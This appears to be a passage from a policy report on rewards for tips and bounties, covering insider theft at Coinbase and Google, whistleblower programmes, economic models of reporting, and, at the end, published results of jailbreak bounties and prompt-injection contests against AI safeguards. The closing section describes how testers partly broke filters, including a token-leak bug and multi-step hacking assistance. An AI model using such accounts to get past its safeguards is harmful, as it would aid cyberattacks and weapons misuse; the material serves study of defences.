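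US prosecutors have also pursued people who impersonated Coinbase staff. A Brooklyn man who took $16 million from about 100 accounts received a 12-year sentence in September 2026, according to Law360's *$16M Coinbase Crypto Thief 'Lolimfeelingevil' Gets 12 Yrs*. In December, *Fake Coinbase Security Alerts* (Stone, 2026) covered charges against a Bronx man over a further $6 million. Neither case has a known connection to the bribed agents, so neither should count as a success for the fund.

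### A fund opened before the breach

The Coinbase fund came too late to provide a warning for customers whose data had already been stolen, but a tip that identified the recruiters in May 2025 could have protected whichever company they approached next. TaskUs said the same criminals had targeted several of Coinbase's other service providers. Hagens Berman's *Coinbase Global, Inc. (COIN) Shares Slide Amid Disclosure of Material Cybersecurity Incident* cites a newspaper report that the rival exchanges Binance and Kraken had fended off the same type of attack.

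The $20 million fund may also have made the criminals trust one another less, since any of them might inform on the rest for the reward. A self-described member of the group told Weiss and Roberts that his team bribed the agents and collected the data, then passed it to other teams that deceived the customers. The teams belonged to a loose network of young hackers known as "the Comm", who coordinate on messaging apps and compete over who can steal the most. There is no public evidence that anyone in the network informed on the others, but police would have good reason to keep such a tip secret.

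A fund meant to give early warning would have to be open before anyone knew of a crime. Coinbase, for example, could have promised $5,000, or seven to ten months' wages, to any support agent whose report led it to confirm that a colleague was copying customer data. Someone at a neighbouring desk might well have noticed a person photographing a screen 200 times a day. Coinbase could have checked the report against camera footage and access logs within days, and paid without waiting for a court. A hundred rewards would have cost $500,000, a small fraction of the $311.2 million the company spent in 2025. This comparison excludes the cost of investigating false tips, and nobody knows whether the person at the next desk would have come forward.

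The company whose data is at stake should run the fund and receive tips about contractors' staff directly. An agent whose team leader is taking bribes cannot safely report to the team leader, and the contractor's management may not be a safe alternative. According to the lawsuit, TaskUs dismissed the human resources team investigating the breach in February 2025, as part of a "pattern of concealment". TaskUs denies the lawsuit's claims, but any contractor that discovers a theft risks losing its client, as TaskUs did, and so has a reason to hide the theft.

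Monitoring can make a reward less necessary. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* reports that Coinbase's security team caught another contractor who had improperly looked up about 30 customers. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an employee after detecting a leak of internal information to someone linked to a criminal group, according to Hackread's *Insider Threat*. Companies are more likely to find, and perhaps to publicise, cases that their own systems can detect. Tips from co-workers would help most when the logs look normal, for example when an agent photographs records they have a legitimate reason to open.

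### What criminals offer

Criminals advertise for insiders on darknet forums, which are hidden from ordinary search engines. *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech*, by the security company Check Point, reports that they usually offer $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access or a specific piece of information.

| Insider sought | Advertised payment |
|---|---|
| Employee of a cloud computing provider | Up to $10,000 |
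| Telecoms employee who can move a customer's phone number to another SIM card | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| Logistics worker who can check or manipulate shipments | $500 to $5,000 |
| Employee of a Russian tax office | $1,000 a week |

These are advertised offers, and some of the advertisers may never have intended to pay. The figures are also a poor guide to what a spy would offer for the weights of a leading AI model, because a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to post the job on a forum.

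Some criminals offer a share of the proceeds instead. Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes in *'You'll never need to work again'* a message offering him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his computer. NDTV's *Criminals Offer Reporter 'Life-Changing' Money To Hack BBC* puts the offer at 15% to 25%. On a ransom the size of the one demanded from Coinbase, that would be $3 million to $5 million.

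The criminal market also has ways to reassure people who doubt that they will be paid. Research by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found brokers and escrow services linking insiders with buyers, as ITPro reported in *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'*. An escrow service holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. An employee with a tip for Coinbase has no such assurance and must rely on the company's goodwill.

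A reward can be useful even if it is smaller than the bribe. An employee who would never take $15,000 from a criminal gives up nothing by reporting the offer, so even a small payment might persuade them to forward the message to the security team instead of deleting it. For an employee who is tempted, the risk of prison and of losing a job makes the bribe worth less than its face value. Someone who has already accepted a bribe is much harder to reach and would probably want a promise of leniency more than a reward.

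But criminals also compete for what honest co-workers know. TrendAI found that some pay referral bonuses to people who bring in other insiders. A worker who knows that a colleague is in debt and angry with the company could sell that information to a criminal recruiter. The company can hardly offer to buy it, because the colleague has done nothing wrong and paying for such gossip would make the workplace miserable.

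Paying for reports of approaches by recruiters avoids this problem, because the employee accuses a stranger instead of a colleague. An employee could cheat by having a friend send the recruitment message. A company could keep the payment small and pay more only if the message contained details that matched other evidence, such as an account name or a cryptocurrency address from an earlier attack.

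### When governments pay

US government programmes differ greatly in how far a case must go before the informant receives anything. The table lists them roughly from the earliest payment trigger to the latest and includes the Coinbase fund for comparison.

| Programme | Payment trigger | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage rewards | Preventing an act of espionage, or an arrest or conviction | Set by the Attorney General |
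| Justice Department, fraud tips | Criminal charges, once public | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| Coinbase fund | Arrest and conviction | $20 million in total |
| Justice Department, corporate crime | A successful forfeiture of more than $1 million | A share of the net proceeds |
| SEC and CFTC | Sanctions of more than $1 million | 10–30% of the money collected |
| Proposed chip-smuggling rewards | Fines for breaking export controls | 10–30% of the money collected |

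The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, run the best-known percentage awards. An informant must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. According to an article on Mondaq, the SEC programme has accounted for more than $6.3 billion in sanctions and more than $2.2 billion in awards since 2011. Those figures imply an average above the 30% limit, probably because the SEC can also pay awards on money that other agencies collect in related cases.

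An SEC rule makes it easier for employees to warn their company first. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it arrived on the date of the internal report. Employees can therefore give the company a chance to act without losing their claim to a reward to someone who goes to the government in the meantime.

Percentage awards are poorly suited to insider threats. They work when a company has made money illegally and can afford a large fine. An engineer who copies a model's weights may go to prison but pay only a small fine, which leaves little for the tipster. If a co-worker's tip stops the engineer before any files leave the company, even a 30% share would be worth nothing, because the tip prevented the harm on which the fine would have been based.

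The US law on espionage rewards allows the Attorney General to pay for information that leads to the "prevention or frustration" of an act of espionage against the United States, as well as for information that leads to an arrest or conviction. Of the triggers in the table, only "prevention or frustration" fits a warning that works completely. However, officials must judge what would have happened without the warning, and the informant has to trust them to do so fairly. Because the law covers only espionage against the United States, it probably wouldn't apply to an employee who sold an AI company's research to an ordinary competitor.

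Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed rewards for tips about chip smuggling in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules through shell companies and false paperwork. The bill would have the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, pay informants from the fines. Funding rewards this way suits smuggling better than theft by an employee, because the smuggler is often a business with money to pay a fine. Warehouse staff, freight agents or data-centre technicians may be the first to notice smuggling.

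### The dispute over early payment

When the Justice Department announced its fraud programme on October 20, 2026, it called the long wait for payment in existing programmes a "critical gap" that discourages prompt tips. Informants who accept the new programme's early payment can still qualify for larger awards later.

Edward Baker criticised the programme a month later in *The Joker's Wild* (2026), published on the website of Justice Connection, a network of former Justice Department employees. He accepts that the delay in other programmes is a legitimate concern, since whistleblowers often put their reputations and finances at risk. But he argues that the new programme will be less effective and less transparent than the existing ones, and that it could further erode the rule of law.

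Baker first objects that it largely duplicates them. The department's corporate whistleblower programme, which began in August 2024, already covers health care fraud. The False Claims Act of 1863 lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. Baker puts recoveries under the act since 1986 at more than $85 billion. He acknowledges that the corporate programme excludes crimes by individuals and forfeitures of $1 million or less, but doubts that this matters much if prosecutors concentrate on the largest frauds, as he thinks they should.

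The department's argument is about timing, so the overlap in subject matter does not answer it. Two programmes can cover the same fraud and still attract different people if one pays years before the other. The exclusions that Baker considers minor for fraud would also be decisive for insider threats, because the offender is usually one person and there may be no large sum to forfeit. A fixed payment that depends on charges would work in such a case, unlike a share of a forfeiture above $1 million.

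Baker also faults the administration's record on fraud, including its pardons of people convicted of large frauds and its weakening of agencies that investigate such cases. This matters to informants because they are paid only if prosecutors choose to bring charges. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can continue the lawsuit alone if the government declines to join, but the new programme gives informants no equivalent option. Someone with evidence against a person prosecutors would rather leave alone might therefore reasonably expect no reward.

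The department pays after a court unseals the charges, and investigators may need months or years to reach that point. The programme covers fraud on federal programmes, and the department's current priorities include hospices, home health care and day care. It does not reward tips about stolen AI secrets. It is relevant to AI companies as an example of a government willing to pay a modest fixed sum before a conviction, but it is too new to show whether this brings in earlier or better tips.

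### Tips about staff at AI companies

No leading AI company has publicly offered a reward for tips about its own employees. Some may pay for such tips privately, through ordinary bonuses or an internal security programme, but employees cannot count on a reward their company has not announced.

The prosecution of former Google engineer Linwei Ding gives some idea of what a co-worker could have reported. According to the federal indictment, Ding began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied the contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

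Google noticed another set of uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier network activity only after learning later that month that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also checked its security footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China.

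The indictment does not describe how Google learned about the conference, and the colleague with the badge may have known nothing about the theft. Still, several people knew part of what Ding was doing before Google worked it out. People at the conference knew that a Google engineer was running a competing business, and the colleague knew that Ding was pretending to be at work. A reward for reporting either fact might have led Google to the files sooner. But the colleague had helped deceive Google and would have needed assurance that they would not be fired for reporting it.

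The case also shows how much the wait for a reward depends on what triggers payment. Prosecutors made the charges public in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. If a tip had exposed him in December 2023, the tipster would have waited about three months for a reward tied to charges and more than two years for one tied to a conviction. An employer that paid after confirming the uploads could have paid within weeks.

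An employee who wants to report the AI company itself might qualify for an SEC award if the company misled investors, for instance by hiding a serious theft or overstating its safety testing. But many dangerous practices would break no securities law. Employment contracts can also discourage claims. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to sign agreements waiving their right to federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures and that it had already removed restrictive terms from its departure agreements.

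The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers but would not pay them. It would prohibit employers from retaliating against employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could allow someone to steal advanced AI technology. An engineer who warned that too many colleagues could copy the model weights would therefore be protected even if nobody had stolen anything.

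Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. The main difference from a reward is that these payments depend on the whistleblower's losses, so someone who gives a valuable warning and keeps the job receives nothing.

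Protection from retaliation may be worth more to a well-paid engineer than a modest reward. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and sees a 10% chance of losing a year's salary by reporting. The expected loss is $40,000, more than the highest payment in the Justice Department's new programme. A law that reliably restored the salary would remove most of that loss. But a lawsuit takes time, and a court cannot make other companies hire someone they regard as disloyal.

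Legal defence funds address part of the delay by paying for lawyers while a dispute continues. Non-profits such as The Signals Network and Psst help technology workers get legal advice, ideally before they disclose anything, when a lawyer can still prevent a serious mistake. Neither kind of support includes a reward for information.

These protections matter less for a co-worker reporting a thief, because the employer is the victim and has good reason to welcome the report. The co-worker's main worries are being wrong about a colleague and being known as an informer. Psst partly addresses the first worry by letting people deposit information in an encrypted store, where its lawyers can look for others with the same concern. A company fund could similarly hold a weak suspicion in confidence until a second report or a monitoring alert supported it, then pay everyone who had contributed.

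## What economic models predict

A co-worker deciding whether to report a thief and a researcher deciding whether to hand over a jailbreak face much the same calculation. Each of them has a reason to report when

p·d·R + M > C + A

R is the reward, p is the chance of receiving it, and d is a discount for delay, since money due in five years is worth less than money today. M is the moral value the person places on reporting. C is the cost of reporting, including the risk of retaliation. A is the value of the best alternative. For most people the alternative is silence, which pays nothing, but it could be a bribe or what a criminal would pay for the jailbreak. *Whither Whistleblowing?* (Engstrom, 2014) similarly describes whistleblowers as people who risk their careers for an uncertain payout.

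### Small and soon, or large and late

Suppose a reporter discounts future money at 10% a year. A company fund offers $20,000 after six months, and the reporter sees a 30% chance of getting it. The average payment is $6,000, worth about $5,700 today. A government programme offers $200,000 after five years, and the reporter sees a 5% chance of getting it. The average payment is $10,000, worth about $6,200 today. The two offers are therefore worth about the same to the reporter, although the government's advertised reward is ten times as large.

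Most people dislike risk, which favours the smaller reward. Say the reporter has $50,000 in savings and values every doubling of that wealth equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. The reporter would then swap the company's offer for about $5,100 in cash today, and the government's for only about $3,200.

Both offers are far below the $40,000 that the engineer in the previous section could expect to lose through retaliation. If money alone had to cover that loss, a fund that paid 30% of reporters after six months would need to offer about $140,000, while one that paid 90% within a month could offer about $45,000. Both funds would spend $40,000 to $42,000 per report on average, so paying more reporters sooner saves a fund little if reporters are indifferent to risk, but much more if they are risk-averse.

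A reward can also crowd out the moral motive, so that M falls as R rises. Engstrom argues that this sets a minimum useful reward, because a very small one may bring in fewer tips than none. Senior managers see more wrongdoing than junior staff but often have specialised careers that are harder to rebuild. Engstrom suggests that stronger protection, which lowers C, may bring in better tips from them than a larger bounty would.

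### False alarms

People who are mistaken or lying may also find it worthwhile to report. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are malicious, and co-workers send tips about 40% of the malicious employees and 1% of the innocent ones. The company receives two true tips and about 100 false ones, so only about 2% of the tips are true. Even though co-workers aren't especially careless, most tips are false because almost everyone is innocent.

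Suppose that a larger reward raises the rates to 60% and 2%. The company learns of one more malicious employee and receives about 100 more false accusations. If each investigation costs $5,000, finding the extra culprit costs about $505,000. That is small compared with Coinbase's losses, but it also requires investigating about 100 more innocent people.

Waiting for a second tip would reduce false alarms. If two co-workers judged each employee independently at the original rates, their lists would share, on average, about one innocent person and 0.8 malicious ones. Someone named twice would have a nearly even chance of being malicious, but the company would miss 84% of its malicious staff. Colleagues also talk to each other, so two tips may come from one rumour, which makes access logs a better second source.

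Engstrom also argues that if tips multiply, an agency with a fixed budget must ignore some of them or spend less time on each. It may then catch fewer wrongdoers, in which case additional whistleblowing would weaken deterrence. Engstrom calls this plausible but not certain, because it depends on whether the loss of accuracy caused by the extra tips outweighs the new cases they reveal.

### Making honest reports pay

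*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) examines how to reward true reports without also rewarding false ones. In its model, an employee knows whether the firm has broken the law and decides whether to accuse it. The employee receives a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty if it acquits. The court sometimes acquits guilty firms and convicts innocent ones.

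An honest report pays if the odds of convicting a guilty firm are higher than the ratio of the penalty to the reward. A false report pays if the odds of convicting an innocent firm are higher than that ratio. To encourage only honest reports, the ratio must lie between the two odds. If courts convict 80% of guilty firms and 10% of innocent ones, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9. With a reward of $100,000, any penalty between about $11,000 and $400,000 deters false reports without deterring honest ones.

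Retaliation changes these limits. If it costs the employee $40,000 whatever the verdict, lying doesn't pay even without a penalty, but honest employees keep quiet once the penalty reaches $200,000. A reward of $50,000 or less produces no reports. Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater accuracy is the only change that always helps. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent firms but makes honest reports less likely to succeed, so it can stop all reporting. They conclude that reward schemes are not viable where courts are unreliable.

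An employer that checks tips against good access logs can judge them somewhat like an accurate court. But the employee in the model knows the truth, while a real co-worker usually has only a suspicion. If a company penalised every tip that turned out to be wrong, a worker who noticed a colleague photographing a screen would probably not report it, so penalties should be reserved for fabricated tips.

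Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) also accounts for the risk of false reports and for what whistleblowers personally lose by reporting. The best reward does not steadily rise or fall as either increases. A likely reason is that compensating whistleblowers is worthwhile only until the necessary reward attracts too many false reports. Givati finds that paying whistleblowers works better than hiring more police and investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

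*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) summarises a later model of the lowest reward that deters a crime. In this model, a less serious crime may need a larger reward. Someone who would gain $40,000 from a theft and lose $100,000 if caught has no financial reason to steal once the chance of capture exceeds 40%. If they would gain $10,000 and lose $12,500, the chance has to exceed 80%, which takes more reports.

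Givati also finds that the reward should be higher when false reports are more likely to succeed. People have less reason to obey the law if a liar can get them punished anyway. A higher reward restores some of that reason because it increases true reports by a larger proportion than false ones. This may be good advice for a government trying to deter fraud, but an employer should be wary of it. In the company of 10,000, false tips would still far outnumber true ones if true tips tripled and false tips rose at all.

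*An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) examines how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the wrongdoers it finds. The best policy depends on why people report, but in general it neither imposes the largest possible penalties nor routinely pursues every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. The model leaves out cash rewards, so it gives no guidance on their size. It does suggest that a fund should find out what motivates its reporters before promising to investigate everything they send.

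Government rewards can also draw tips away from the employer, who is often best placed to prevent harm. Iwasaki (2025) finds that as government rewards grow, employees at first become more likely to report internally, then less likely, until internal reporting stops. A plausible explanation is that a moderate reward makes a company take its employees' reports seriously, while a very large one leads employees to go straight to the government. The best reward balances the harm prevented by internal reports against the deterrence created by external ones. This is a reason to keep government rewards for tips about AI companies below the level at which employees would stop warning the company's security team.

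### Bounties for people who might attack

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in *Management Science*, models a hacker's choice between reporting a vulnerability and misusing it. In the model, a firm has one undiscovered vulnerability, and the firm and the hackers all search for it at once. Each searcher's chance of finding it first is that searcher's effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for the difficulty of the search. The firm offers one reward to the first outsider who reports the vulnerability, and a hacker who finds it compares the reward with the profit from misusing it.

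A bounty affects different hackers differently. Casual searchers, who could make little from an attack, start looking for flaws because of the reward and so do some of the firm's testing. Persuadable attackers report flaws they would otherwise have misused. Committed attackers could make so much from an attack that they ignore the bounty. Winning over the persuadable attackers can make a bounty worthwhile even if outsiders are worse than the firm's own staff at finding flaws. For example, if a hacker could sell a flaw for $20,000 and its misuse would cost the firm $1 million, a reward of $21,000 leaves both better off.

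But the firm must offer the same $21,000 to casual searchers who would have accepted much less. The model predicts that firms will offer rewards no higher than would be best for society, and often lower, so some persuadable attackers will still attack. If attackers could earn a lot elsewhere and many casual searchers join, the firm's best reward may fall, in some cases to zero. The article cites Apple's policy as a partial remedy. Apple pays at most half the maximum reward for a basic proof of concept without a working exploit, which discourages casual searchers more than people who already know how to attack. The article also cites Uber, which once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, ten times the top reward on its public list.

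Even when a bounty improves security overall, committed attackers may search harder, because the firm does less of its own testing when outsiders help. In the model, government fines for breaches work best for firms that are good at finding their own flaws, and government subsidies for bounties work best for firms that are not. Applying the wrong policy can make society worse off.

The article argues that bounties will stay useful even as AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos help firms find their own flaws, because the firms will still want to divert attackers. By this reasoning, a private jailbreak programme gains more from attracting a hobbyist who might otherwise sell a jailbreak than someone who never would, but OpenAI's vetting of applicants probably favours the second group. The model also assumes that the firm fixes a reported flaw immediately and at no cost. Developers can rarely do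 this with a jailbreak, and a report is worth less if the attack keeps working afterwards.

### Filters and deposits

Bounty platforms have started making reports harder to submit because AI tools have made bad ones easy to write. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a reward. Cantina asks for a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models whether such rules help the companies that receive the reports.

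In one model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. When a bounty platform adds a rule that takes researchers time or money to follow, some of them leave. Attackers don't use the platform, so they don't have to follow the rule. The company has fewer reports to read, but attackers find more of the flaws first.

In the main numerical example, the rule cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports were free, the rule would raise the company's total cost from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. The rule does better as triage becomes more expensive. It breaks even at a triage burden of about 0.21 and saves the company about 1.05 units at 0.4. The break-even point falls to 0.12 when a breach costs a third as much, so the rule is less useful to companies that would lose more from a breach.

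A platform could easily mistake a harmful rule for a success, because the researchers who stay succeed more often even though the group as a whole finds fewer flaws. Those who stay have fewer rivals and search harder, so in the example each one's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

Oyama and colleagues prefer filters that remove worthless reports without discouraging good researchers. A filter has to be accurate, because a researcher who expects a wrongful rejection may not bother to report. They cite the security company GitGuardian, which received no bounty for reporting leaked private keys because reviewers wanted proof that the company could get only by carrying out an attack. AI developers have an advantage because they can run a reported jailbreak automatically on a test system before a person reads the report.

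A refundable deposit can help filter out spam. Suppose the deposit is $50, and reviewers keep it for 90% of spam but only 2% of genuine reports. A spammer loses $45 per report on average, and a genuine researcher loses $1. Deposits would be a poor idea for tips about colleagues, because most honest suspicions turn out to be wrong and few people would stake money on them.

The model probably makes barriers look worse than they are. Every report in it comes from an expert and costs the same to process, so it leaves out spam, which the rules are mainly meant to stop. Its numbers are also illustrative, and assuming smaller profits for attackers can turn a rule from harmful to helpful. However, in the main example, a company that adjusts its reward after every rule change never gains from the barrier, because it could already have reduced the number of researchers by paying less.

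Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule certainly helped if it saved more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. If a breach costs $1 million and the company receives two fewer such reports, the rule would have to save more than $2 million to pass. Few rules would pass, but one that fails may still have helped, because attackers might never have found the two unreported flaws.

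### How people could exploit a reward fund

Percentage awards give witnesses a reason to wait. Suppose a fraud would lead to a fine of $10 million today or $40 million in two years. A 30% award would grow from $3 million to $12 million, which is worth $9.9 million today at a 10% discount rate. Depoorter and De Mot (2004), in *Whistle Blowing*, show that rewards tied to the money recovered can let a fraud run longer than is good for society. Competition between witnesses weakens this incentive, since another might report first. Under the False Claims Act, nobody else may join a suit that the government has started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013). But Depoorter and De Mot argue that competition is not enough, because stigma and career damage keep potential rivals quiet.

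The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. Under its rules, prompt, blameless informants also normally receive the full 30% when that comes to $5 million or less (Code of Federal Regulations, *Criteria for determining amount of award*, 2026). In the example, an informant who reported at once would probably receive $3 million. One who waited until the fine reached $40 million would still receive more, because the minimum award of 10% would be $4 million. A fixed reward, like the Justice Department's early payment for fraud tips, gives no such reason to wait because it does not grow with the harm.

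People might also stage a threat in order to report it. The $5,000 reward suggested earlier for support agents would tempt some of them to plant a phone containing customer records in a colleague's drawer. For an agent who earns $600 a month and risks losing a year's wages, the fraud would be profitable on average unless the company detected at least 41% of fakes. For an engineer who earns $400,000 a year, a detection rate of just over 1% would remove the profit. Funds for low-paid staff therefore need especially careful checks. These funds should pay only for evidence that the reporter could not have created, such as access logs from before the tip, and should refer fabricated cases to the police. The SEC's rules also allow it to reduce an award if the informant took part in the violation or profited from it.

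An engineer who knows the weak points of a safety filter could collude with a friend outside the company, who would claim the bounty and share it. The report would be true, but the company would be paying extra for information the engineer already owed it, and the engineer might start leaving flaws in place. The company can make employees, contractors and people who recently left ineligible for any share, and have someone other than the filter's author investigate how each flaw arose.

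Employees can also collude with the people they could report. Buccirossi and colleagues show that guilty managers can use an internal reporting channel to find out who knows about the wrongdoing and pay for silence. In the reporter's inequality, this raises A. They recommend that external programmes not require people to report internally first. Rewards can also break up collusion between criminals. Buccirossi and colleagues describe an earlier model by Spagnolo in which the first gang member to confess receives a reward paid from the others' fines. Members then trust each other less, and the gang may never form. The rule works only if gang members can afford the fines, and it conflicts with refusing rewards to culprits. A fund could exclude the organisers but pay the people they recruited.

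Researchers may hoard techniques in the hope of a better price. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND data on how often two parties independently find the same software flaw. The rate was below 1% over ninety days and about 40% over fourteen years, so a researcher who waits three months is unlikely to lose the discovery to a rival. Suppose someone has a jailbreak worth $25,000 now and sees a 10% chance that the reward will double within ninety days. With a discount for delay and a 1% chance that someone else reports it first, waiting is worth about $26,600. If there is also a 10% chance that the developer will change its filters and block the jailbreak first, waiting is worth only about $23,900. Frequent updates to safeguards therefore discourage hoarding. A developer could also extend OpenAI's thirty-day promise of back-payment to a year.

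### Paying for harm that never happened

A tip that prevents a theft earns nothing under a percentage award, so a co-worker would earn more by letting the theft succeed before reporting it. The SEC may consider "potential harm" when setting an award, but the award must still fall within its usual percentages of the money collected.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed fine-insured bounties, which could solve part of the problem. The law would set a large fine for an offence and give the money to whoever exposed the offender. Everyone who might commit the offence would have to carry insurance to cover the fine. Someone who exposed an engineer with no savings could then still receive a large reward, and the insurer would have a reason to monitor the people it covered.

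To reward early warnings, the fine would have to apply to a dangerous act even if it caused no damage. Suppose that one in fifty unauthorised copies of a model's weights leads to a loss of $500 million. The average loss per copy is then $10 million, so the law could set the fine at that amount. A co-worker who reported the copy before it left the building would collect the full $10 million. If a company with 10,000 employees had two proven cases a year, insurance against the fines would cost about $2,000 per employee each year, before the insurer's expenses and profit.

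However, a $10 million reward would create serious problems. Two friends could agree that one will copy the weights, the other will report it, and they will split the insurer's money. Prison would deter many people from trying this, but perhaps not everyone when the reward is that large. Even a false accusation with a 1% chance of success would be worth $100,000 on average, so deterring it would require a penalty of more than about $101,000, and the accuser might need insurance too. The thief would also no longer pay the fine personally, which is one reason insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate crimes. Giving the tipster 1% of the fine and the state the rest would reduce these temptations, but the scheme would then be close to an ordinary fixed reward.

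The offence also needs a clear definition. Engstrom warns that when the law is vague, people who can profit from enforcing it will push it beyond its intended limits. Unlike "copying weights without permission", which is fairly clear, "training a model unsafely" is vague, so a multimillion-dollar bounty for proving it would attract accusations against any developer whose methods were debatable.

Fine-insured bounties may work better when the fines fall on companies rather than on individual employees. A government could fine developers for specific security failures, such as letting too many people copy the weights, and give part of the fine to the employee who reported the failure, even if nobody had stolen anything. A small developer would need insurance to guarantee payment, and its insurer might require better controls before issuing a policy.

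A company doesn't need a new law to reward warnings about theft by its own staff. It can base a fixed reward on the loss it expects to avoid. In the example above, a reward of $100,000 would be 1% of that loss.

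## What timed bounties and contests on AI safeguards found

AI developers have also paid outsiders to attack particular safeguards for a fixed period, and some have published the results. These results give an idea of how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, which a bounty's rules don't show.

The table covers the main tests. The figures for the 2024 bounty come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), those for the February 2025 challenge from Anthropic's website, and those for 2026 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describe the two contests run by Gray Swan, a security company.

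| Test | Participants | Effort | Prize | Success criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | 405 invited, about 183 active | About 4,700 hours | Up to $15,000 | Answers to ten forbidden questions, at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's | No success |
| Anthropic public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid in total | Passing eight levels of forbidden questions | Four people passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
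| Public bounty on Fable-style safeguards, 2026 | Not stated | About 1,000 hours | Not stated | Completing offensive hacking tasks | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty on Fable 5, 2026 | Vetted testers, number not stated | 2,000 submissions | Not stated | Completing offensive hacking tasks | No success |
| Gray Swan agent contest, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | Making an agent break a stated rule | Over 62,000 successes |
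| Gray Swan prompt injection contest | 464 | 271,588 chats | Not stated | Making an agent act on planted instructions | 8,648 successes |

### Anthropic's first tests

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2024 participants attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI grader compared each answer with a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain. Nobody met the target on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, nobody met it on more than six. The participants did extract some harmful information, so someone who needed only one answer might have succeeded.

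One participant seemed to have won, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. The system had kept sending up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after a filter flagged an answer. The participant's report may still have been the most useful of the bounty, since an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

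The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it easier to defend but impractical to use. In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack an updated version online for a week. This time someone found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran another private bounty that spring, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet released. When that bounty ended in May, Anthropic (2025) moved the participants into a continuing programme but did not announce a result.

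The hours reported for these tests are estimates. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours for the 2024 bounty from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Because some people join a bounty for the free access to a model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted queries in later tests only from users whose requests the filters had refused more than 5% of the time.

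### The bounty before Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of those hours were spent attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards for the public part of the bounty. Only the private part tested Fable 5. The two models' safeguards were not identical because they include probes, which read a model's internal activity and have to be trained separately for each model.

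The tasks included exploiting software vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on most or all of the tasks. The two narrow jailbreaks worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

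Anthropic inferred the 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts, or one attempt every 36 seconds. It acknowledged that participants could not connect their own software to the model to automate an attack, or rewind a conversation after a filter had blocked it. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

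Specialists made more progress than the bounty's participants. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt a method that exploited one vulnerability in the Firefox browser.

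### What 1,000 hours without a success can show

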